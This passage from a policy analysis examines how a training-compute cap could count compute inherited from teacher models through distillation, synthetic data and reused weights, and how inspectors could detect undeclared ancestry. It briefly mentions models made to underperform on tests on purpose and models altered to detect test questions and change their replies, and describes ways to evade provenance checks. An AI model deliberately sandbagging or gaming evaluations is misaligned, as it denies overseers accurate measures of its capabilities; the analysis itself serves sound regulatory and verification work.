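By this estimate, the teacher helped about as much as 50% more training would have. But the estimate is uncertain, because the student's advantage over ordinary training is 0.6% of the loss and the formulas are accurate only to about 1%. A 1% error in the student's loss would put the answer anywhere from 7.5e22 to 3.5e23. The example is also far outside the range of the experiments.

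The result also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. If that model can be any size, the most compute-efficient way to reach a loss of 1.867 is to train about 24 billion weights on 380 billion tokens, which takes 5.4e22 FLOP. That is less than the student's own training used, because developers train small models for longer than is efficient so that they cost less to run. A regulator would have to specify the comparison model and make sure that the recorded compute never fell below the compute actually used.

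Another problem is that the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes three estimates that it halves every six to eight months. At a threefold improvement a year, the compute needed to match the student would fall from 1.4e23 to 4.8e22 FLOP after one year. The regulator could freeze the comparison at a set date, as the California draft did, but then every later improvement in algorithms would raise the records of new models, including those without a teacher.

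*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024; not the JRC study with the same main title) examines a related measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now because researchers have not agreed on which test to use or when in a model's life to apply it. Developers could also choose favourable tests or make a model underperform on purpose, and outsiders may need proprietary information to check the result.

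Their most serious objection under a cap is that performance is known only after training, and forecasts of it are unreliable. The rule would therefore lose the main advantage of limiting compute instead of capability. But it would need no information from the teacher's owner, because the regulator would measure the student directly.

### A lower cap for taught models

legal if student training < cap / 10

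Pistillo and Villalobos propose dividing the threshold by the factor by which a teacher reduces training compute, which they estimate at up to about 10. The EU's threshold would fall from 1e25 to 1e24 FLOP for models made by distillation or related methods. The same factor would lower a cap of 1e24 FLOP to 1e23. The student's own training took 9.6e22 FLOP, so it would be legal, at 4% under the limit. If generation compute also counted, its 3.8e23 FLOP alone would be almost four times the limit.

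The factor of ten rests on this evidence:

| Model or method | Reported saving | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | 10 times less compute | the student with ChatGPT, one of its teachers |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller | the student's size with its teacher's |
| DistilBERT | 40% smaller | the student's size with its teacher's |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute | distillation from Llama 2 7B |
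| MiniLLM | 60% less compute | distilled and ordinary models with equal performance |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps | game-playing agents with and without teachers |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute | matching an earlier agent by reusing it |

The saving that the rule needs is the difference in compute between a taught model and an equally capable untaught one, which most of these figures do not measure. TinyBERT and DistilBERT show how much smaller a student can be than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a student can be ten times smaller and infer that its developer can use up to ten times less compute for comparable or better capability, but smaller students usually lose some of the teacher's ability. Orca's figure has the same problem, since using a tenth of ChatGPT's compute is a tenfold saving only if Orca is as capable as ChatGPT.

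MiniMA also inherited its teacher's weights, so the teacher's compute should count in full anyway. The figures for kickstarting and reincarnation do compare performance, but not for language models.

MiniLLM is the only entry that compares language models at equal performance. Its saving of 60% is a factor of 2.5, which would set the limit for taught models at 4e23 instead of 1e23. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure the saving, and call for more precise research.

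The rule nevertheless has advantages. The regulator would need to know only whether the model had a teacher and how much compute its own training used. A small email sorter would be legal however large its teacher was. The rule would also stop the chain of ten generations described earlier, because pretraining each new model took 6e23 FLOP, six times the limit for a taught model.

But this rule gives developers an incentive to use the largest available teacher and run it as much as possible. A developer could have the 70-billion-weight teacher write 20 trillion tokens and keep the best 2 trillion. This would take 2.8e24 FLOP, none of which would count. Generation compute therefore needs its own limit.

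The other difficulty is deciding which models count as taught. If training on any model-written text qualifies, a developer who trains a model with 9e23 FLOP and adds a few thousand synthetic examples faces a limit of 1e23. Microsoft's phi-4 used 8.4e23 FLOP for its own training, more than eight times that limit. Since most developers now use some synthetic data, the lower limit could apply to nearly everyone. If the rule instead applies only above a minimum amount of model-written text, developers will stay just below that amount. Under either rule, a developer who conceals a teacher gets a limit ten times higher.

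Enforcement would also be harder at the lower figure, since Pistillo and Villalobos found hundreds of models above 1e23 FLOP at the end of 2024.

### The results compared

The table adds a second case, in which the same teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. That training took 6.3e24 FLOP, so the teacher would be legal only if it predated the cap. The table compares records in FLOP with a cap of 1e24, except in the row for the lower cap.

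| Rule | Origin | Teacher at 8.4e23 | Older teacher at 6.3e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training only | end point | 9.6e22, below | 9.6e22, below |
| Generation compute only | European Commission | 3.8e23, below | 3.8e23, below |
| Share by use, at 10% | constructed | 4.6e23, below | 1.01e24, above |
| Divided among five students | constructed | 5.4e23, below | 1.6e24, above |
| Fixed discount of one half | constructed, after Epoch AI | 8.0e23, below | 3.5e24, above |
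| Same performance without a teacher | researchers' measure | about 1.4e23, below | about 1.2e23, below |
| Tenfold lower cap | Pistillo and Villalobos | 9.6e22, below 1e23 | 9.6e22, below 1e23 |
| Full counting | end point | 1.2e24, above | 6.7e24, above |

All six partial rules allow the student of the smaller teacher, but only three allow the student of the older teacher. Those three do not depend on how much compute trained the teacher. The performance estimate even falls slightly, from 1.4e23 to 1.2e23, because of the capacity gap, though the difference is well within the formula's error.

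### Whether measurement can supply the fraction

The fraction could be chosen by measuring the teacher's contribution and dividing it by the teacher's training compute. For the student in the example, the contribution is 4.8e22 FLOP according to the scaling formulas, or 6% of the teacher's 8.4e23. MiniLLM's saving of 60% would make the student equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 2.4e23 FLOP, which implies a fraction of 17%. A tenfold saving would imply 103%, slightly more than all of the teacher's training compute.

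The fraction also changes with the teacher. For the older teacher, the scaling formulas give less than half a per cent. The fraction can also be negative, since ordinary training outperforms distillation once the student has enough data and compute.

A regulator might even add compute for the teacher after testing the student model on mathematics, but subtract it after testing general knowledge. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, a 7-billion-weight model trained on a teacher's answers scored 77 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74 for a model trained on the original answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on the teacher's answers scored 55, compared with 69 for the other model.

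Davidson and colleagues report an even wider spread across techniques applied after initial training. Most techniques they surveyed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Generating training data is only one of the five kinds of technique they cover, so these figures are not estimates for teachers. If a regulator used them anyway, a factor of 5 would put the student at 4.8e23 FLOP, below the cap, and a factor of 20 would put it at 1.9e24 FLOP, above it.

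No single fraction therefore measures what students receive. A separate estimate for each student would track capability better in principle, but it would turn every approval into a dispute about benchmarks and comparison models. The developer would know far more than the regulator about both and would benefit from a low estimate.

A crude fixed share is better for a cap because it can limit a chain of models even if nobody knows how much each model passes on. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distillation never beat direct training with the same total compute, teacher included. If that holds for other kinds of training, a student can't be better than its lineage's total compute would allow, and a flat discount limits that total to the cap divided by s:

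| Share of each teacher counted | Most compute a chain can accumulate (FLOP) | Left for the student of a first-generation teacher at the cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1e25 | 9e23 |
| One quarter | 4e24 | 7.5e23 |
| One half | 2e24 | 5e23 |
| All | 1e24 | 0 |

These figures leave out generation compute, which would reduce both columns. The evidence for the limit comes from average loss on web text, and reasoning might transfer more efficiently. Later models in a long chain would also have less and less compute left for their own training. But the regulator can choose a share by deciding how far above the cap a chain may go. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable and does not require a measurement for each student.

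Counting half of a teacher's compute is no more exact than counting 40% or 60%. If the teacher had used the full cap, its student would have 5e23 FLOP left, more than enough for the email sorter. The rule would still forbid any student of R1, because R1's training took about 4e24 FLOP and half of that exceeds the cap. A special limit for students of older models could be more lenient.

Whatever share the regulator chooses, the compute record should list student training, generation and teacher training separately, before any discount. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports of this kind, along with reviews of the accounting standard as often as every three or six months. If later experiments showed that students keep more from their teachers than expected, the regulator could raise the share and recalculate every record without asking developers for new data. The results would still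 depend on accurate reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to get round a threshold.

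## Which links an inspector could establish

If a developer hides an ancestor, a counting rule works only when someone else can find it. Reused weights are the easiest link to prove, because the evidence is in the model itself. With merged weights, an inspector can show that the merged models share a base, but may not be able to tell which of that base's descendants were used. Distillation is hard to prove without the developer's records. Training on another model's text is harder still to prove, because that text can be labeled as human writing even in complete records.

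### What a developer would have to log

For verification, Erben and colleagues want developers to keep details of the hardware used in each training phase, its utilisation, the length of the run, the model's architecture and the method behind the compute estimate. That list covers a run's compute but not its ancestry. For a cumulative cap, each checkpoint's log would also need:

- a hash of the checkpoint and of every parent
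- the hash and source of each dataset, and how often the run passed over it
- for model-written text, the generator's identity and the numbers of tokens it read, wrote and had accepted
- the order of the training data, the random seeds and the training code
- intermediate checkpoints

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer who has filed the parent model's hash cannot later substitute a different parent. But a hash does not prove that the logged run took place.

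To check that, an inspector can repeat parts of the run. If a run of 1e24 FLOP saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training between two of them takes 1e21 FLOP, and repeating ten such segments takes 1% of the run's compute. The results should match closely, though not exactly, because chips can add numbers in different orders. If the developer faked a tenth of the segments, ten segments chosen at random would include a fake one about 65% of the time. The inspector should always repeat the first segment, because a hidden parent's weights would be loaded at the start. A developer who claims to have started from random weights can supply the seed, which the inspector can use to regenerate those weights.

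A merge takes so little compute that the inspector can repeat all of it. Repeating a segment of training can also reveal distillation, because the weight updates depend on the teacher's probabilities and can't be reproduced from the text alone. The developer therefore has to supply those probabilities, and the inspector can run the declared teacher on a sample to check that they match. If the developer declares a generator for synthetic data, the inspector can rerun it to check some of its answers, but a segment trained on synthetic text reproduces perfectly even if the log labels the text as human-written.

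Monitoring the chips helps detect large amounts of generation. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, monitors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. If the log in the earlier distillation example listed only the student's training, the monitors would see 2.8e23 FLOP of unexplained use from running the teacher. They would not notice the 3e20 FLOP needed for a dataset like the one DeepSeek made with R1. Text bought from another company would not appear on the developer's chips, so the authority would have to compare the buyer's log with the seller's.

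### Finding shared weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that need only the weights of two models. The simpler test pairs each unit in one model with the unit in the other that has the most similar weights. If one model descends from the other, units usually pair with those in the same position, because training rarely rearranges them. If the models started from different random weights, the pairing is random. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match this well by chance.

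Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all of them. One related model, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after leaving its Llama 2 base, more than a third as many as the base was trained on. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent, so an inspector searching a large register could use a strict cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a hundred million, comparing a new model with the 80,000 Llama variants on Hugging Face would produce a false alarm less than once in 1,000 searches.

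A developer can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, but a second test allows for this. In most current language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a developer must shuffle both sets the same way or the model breaks. The test matches one model's units with the other's twice, using each set's responses to sample text in turn, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave values near zero for every related pair. For the 141 unrelated pairs, its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as chance would produce. The test still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced a layer's main weights with a wider network trained from scratch to imitate them.

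The second test can also identify which parts of a model came from another. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta kept when pruning it to make Llama 3.2 3B. An inspector could use the test to check a developer's claim to have reused only a model's image encoder, not its language network.

The tests count a student model trained from random weights as independent of its teacher, so a developer could hide a model's origin by distilling it into a fresh copy. For the 20-billion-weight copy described earlier, that would take 1.6e23 FLOP, enough for chip monitors to notice. The tests also cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. If a developer declares a base model with a record of 6e23 FLOP but started from a descendant of that base with a record of 9e23 FLOP, the new model is related to both.

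A test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) could probably settle such cases. Models memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. If a developer shuffled the training data, only a model influenced by that run should be systematically better at predicting the later text. An unrelated model trained on the same data shows no such pattern, because its data was in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models against the order of their base model's data. The p-value was around 1e-8 or lower in all but six cases.

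The test also works on a single phase of training, so an inspector could apply it to the 3e23 FLOP that separates the declared base from the suspected parent. It requires the order of the training data, which few companies publish, but a cap could require developers to log it. The inspector needs only the probabilities the suspect model gives to text, not its weights, and can estimate those probabilities from the model's answers if necessary.

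Other tests compare models' outputs and need no record of training. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. It identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived were correctly identified. That is accurate enough to choose whom to inspect, but a regulator could not ban a model on evidence that is wrong up to one time in ten. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Developers could also try to evade these tests. *Stemma* (2026), another test based on outputs, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to detect the test questions or change its replies to them.

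### Detecting a teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for teachers by comparing a student with an earlier checkpoint of itself. Each candidate teacher answers a set of questions, and the test scores each answer:

score = average log p(token) under the student − average log p(token) under the earlier checkpoint

A high score means that training made the student more likely to write what this teacher writes. The comparison is essential, since a student may assign high probability to a teacher's text simply because the text is easy to predict.

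The researchers fine-tuned 19 student models, each on text from one of three teachers, and had the test choose among four candidate teachers. It identified the right one almost every time, and in a further experiment it succeeded after only 32 training examples. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from R1's text.

Deciding whether a student had a teacher at all was harder, because the true teacher might not be among the candidates. The test needs a cut-off for how far the leading candidate must be ahead of the next. When Rawat and colleagues set it using other students of the same teachers, they detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false accusations. But they detected only one of the seven students of a Llama model that does not produce long reasoning. When they set the cut-off without using any students of the true teacher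 and then removed that teacher from the candidates, they wrongly accused another model in 5 of 19 cases.

Accuracy also depends on what the inspector can see. When only R1's final answers were available, without its reasoning, the test never identified R1. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, so the authority would need the power to obtain it. Accuracy also fell, from 100% to 50%, when the teacher, Llama, was told to write its solutions in a special format unknown to the tester. Showing the candidates some of the student's answers raised it to 75%. All these experiments used one teacher in the last stage of training. A student that learned from several teachers during pretraining would be a harder case, and might have no earlier checkpoint free of their influence.

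Inspectors might also try to identify which text a student model trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a method that ranked a distillation example above an unused one about 86% of the time on one dataset. The same method did worse than chance when applied to pretraining text.

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by marking the text the teacher generates. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a scheme in which the owner uses a secret key to make the teacher slightly favour certain tokens, then tests whether a student favours them too. A treaty could require such marks on every closed model. They would not help with public weights, since anyone running the model could leave them out. Rawat and colleagues also cite work showing that later training can weaken or remove the marks.

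| Link | Checking the developer's log | Without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Reused weights | repeat the first segment | near certain from weights, often strong from outputs |
| Merged weights | repeat the whole merge | weights show a shared base, but not which siblings were merged |
| Distillation | repeat a segment with the teacher's predictions | probably similar to synthetic data |
| Synthetic data | regenerate a sample, if the log names the generator | good for known teachers with visible reasoning, otherwise unreliable |
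| Stray web text | no generator to check | no practical test |

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, an effect researchers discovered in 2025, makes it harder to define a teacher model's influence. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says owls.

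In the original experiments, this worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. The discoverers explain that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also attributes the weaker transfer between different models to features specific to each model.

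Later results differ on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small adapter. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% without it. Feng and colleagues also saw almost no transfer from ordinary full training on 25,800 examples. The student chose cats 3% of the time after full training, compared with 87% with the smallest adapter. But with far more data, full training transferred the preference too.

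Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared base is necessary, using small models whose history is public. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student whose teacher had no preference:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
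|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. These models had at most about a billion weights, so the percentages may not hold for large ones.

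A regulator defining ancestry should not exempt model-written data just because it looks harmless. Even lists of numbers can carry traces, unnoticeable to a reader, of the model that generated them. The log should name that model whatever the data contains.

The subliminal learning experiments are a reason to record a link even when its compute is negligible, because if a teacher turns out to have a dangerous trait, the authority will want to find all its students. The experiments do not show that a teacher's compute should count in full, because they transferred preferences, such as a favourite animal, rather than a capability that takes 1e24 FLOP to acquire. They do not justify counting only teachers that share a base with the student either, since R1's solutions, which included visible reasoning, also helped another company's models.

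### Undeclared teachers and model-written web text

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that others collect their models' outputs on a large scale, according to Rawat and colleagues. The companies look for this in their own records, for example by linking accounts through their internet addresses. Such records can show that someone collected the text, but not that anyone trained on it. The companies also have a commercial interest in the accusation, so an authority would have to examine the records itself. A patient buyer could hide among ordinary customers by dividing a dataset of 4 billion tokens among 1,000 accounts, each collecting 4 million.

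Evidence from the student model can support evidence from the logs. Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with a preview version released in November 2024, two months before R1. Of the candidate teachers, R1 clearly best matched the changes between the two versions, which suggests that Alibaba trained the final model on R1's text. The researchers call such findings preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. A regulator could use a result like this to demand the training data or interview staff. The plan by Scher and colleagues includes interviews and whistleblower protection, which may be the best way to find a small hidden dataset, because the people who prepared it know where it came from.

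Text on the open web creates the opposite problem by giving models too many ancestors. General web collections now contain answers from many models, so a strict lineage graph would make almost every new model a descendant of most of the popular ones. Suppose a collection of 10 trillion tokens includes one page written by a model trained with 1e25 FLOP. Counting half of that model's training would add 5e24 FLOP, five times the cap, to the record of anyone who used the collection.

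Inspectors cannot solve this by identifying the text. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the usual detectors of model-written text as inexact and often unreliable. Their own method can link a few hundred tokens to a particular model, but only by retraining the last part of that model several times on reshuffled data. For a model at the cap, each retraining of the last 1% would take 1e22 FLOP. That might be worthwhile for one disputed dataset, but not for billions of web pages.

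The exemption for stray web text has to depend on how the developer collected it, because a developer could otherwise post its own synthetic text on a website and then scrape it. The log should list the web addresses behind each collection so that inspectors can compare the collection with an independent web archive. If one obscure site supplies a tenth of a developer's data but almost none of the archive, the text from that site should count as a synthetic dataset. Pages that a developer selects because a strong model wrote them should also count as one.

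### Filling the gaps in a record

Some records will be incomplete even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer wants to reuse an old 8-billion-weight model whose maker never said how many tokens it was trained on. If the regulator assumes a standard estimate of 15 trillion tokens, the model's record is 7.2e23 FLOP. If it assumes the highest plausible figure, 40 trillion, the record is 1.9e24 FLOP, which exceeds a cap of 1e24, so nobody may train the model further.

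As with undocumented adapters, a standard estimate gives the person filing the record a reason to withhold the true figure if they know it is higher. Using the worst plausible value instead removes that incentive. This is fair for anything made after the cap takes effect, because the maker could have kept a log.

For older models, assuming the worst value would punish developers for records that someone else failed to keep. The authority could instead publish one estimate for each widely used old model and require everyone who used the model to apply it. Epoch AI has already made such estimates for many of these models, including R1. If the weight tests show that a model has an undeclared relative, the authority should assume that the model descends from the relative with the largest record that existed at the time, until the developer proves otherwise.

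Ignoring links below a minimum share would simplify the records, but it is unsafe for weights because a developer can scale up a parent's changes before merging that parent at a 1% share. It is also unsafe for text if the regulator measures the share as a percentage of the training data. R1's solutions, at 4 billion tokens, would be 0.04% of a run on 10 trillion tokens, despite their large effect.

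A fixed number of tokens is a better measure. If the cut-off were 100 million tokens, the company with the email sorter could use its 10 million tokens of examples without inheriting any of the teacher's training. The cut-off would have to apply to the total from all teachers across the whole lineage, or a developer could avoid it by using 99 million tokens from each of 50 models. The exemption should cover only the teacher's training, so the link and the compute used to generate the text would stay in the log. Even a small amount of text can pass something on. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred distinct samples, used repeatedly, transferred about 90% as much of a preference as 20,000 did. That doesn't show that so few samples could transfer a difficult skill, but the regulator should be able to lower the cut-off if they can.

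If ancestors from before a set start date did not count, the authority would not have to reconstruct years of undocumented history. For weights, this would be too lenient a rule, since anyone could continue training R1 without counting the 4e24 FLOP already used to train it. MIRI's separate limit on further training of old models is safer. A start date makes more sense for web text, because an archive from before that date is a fixed collection whose hash inspectors can check.

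The cutoff date should be no later than the day governments announce it. With 1e25 FLOP, a 70-billion-weight generator can write about 70 trillion tokens, more than three times what an 8-billion-weight model could train on under the cap. If developers had a year's notice, they could stockpile that text and use it for years without counting any of the compute spent generating it. Governments could prevent this by exempting only public archives that existed on the day of the announcement.
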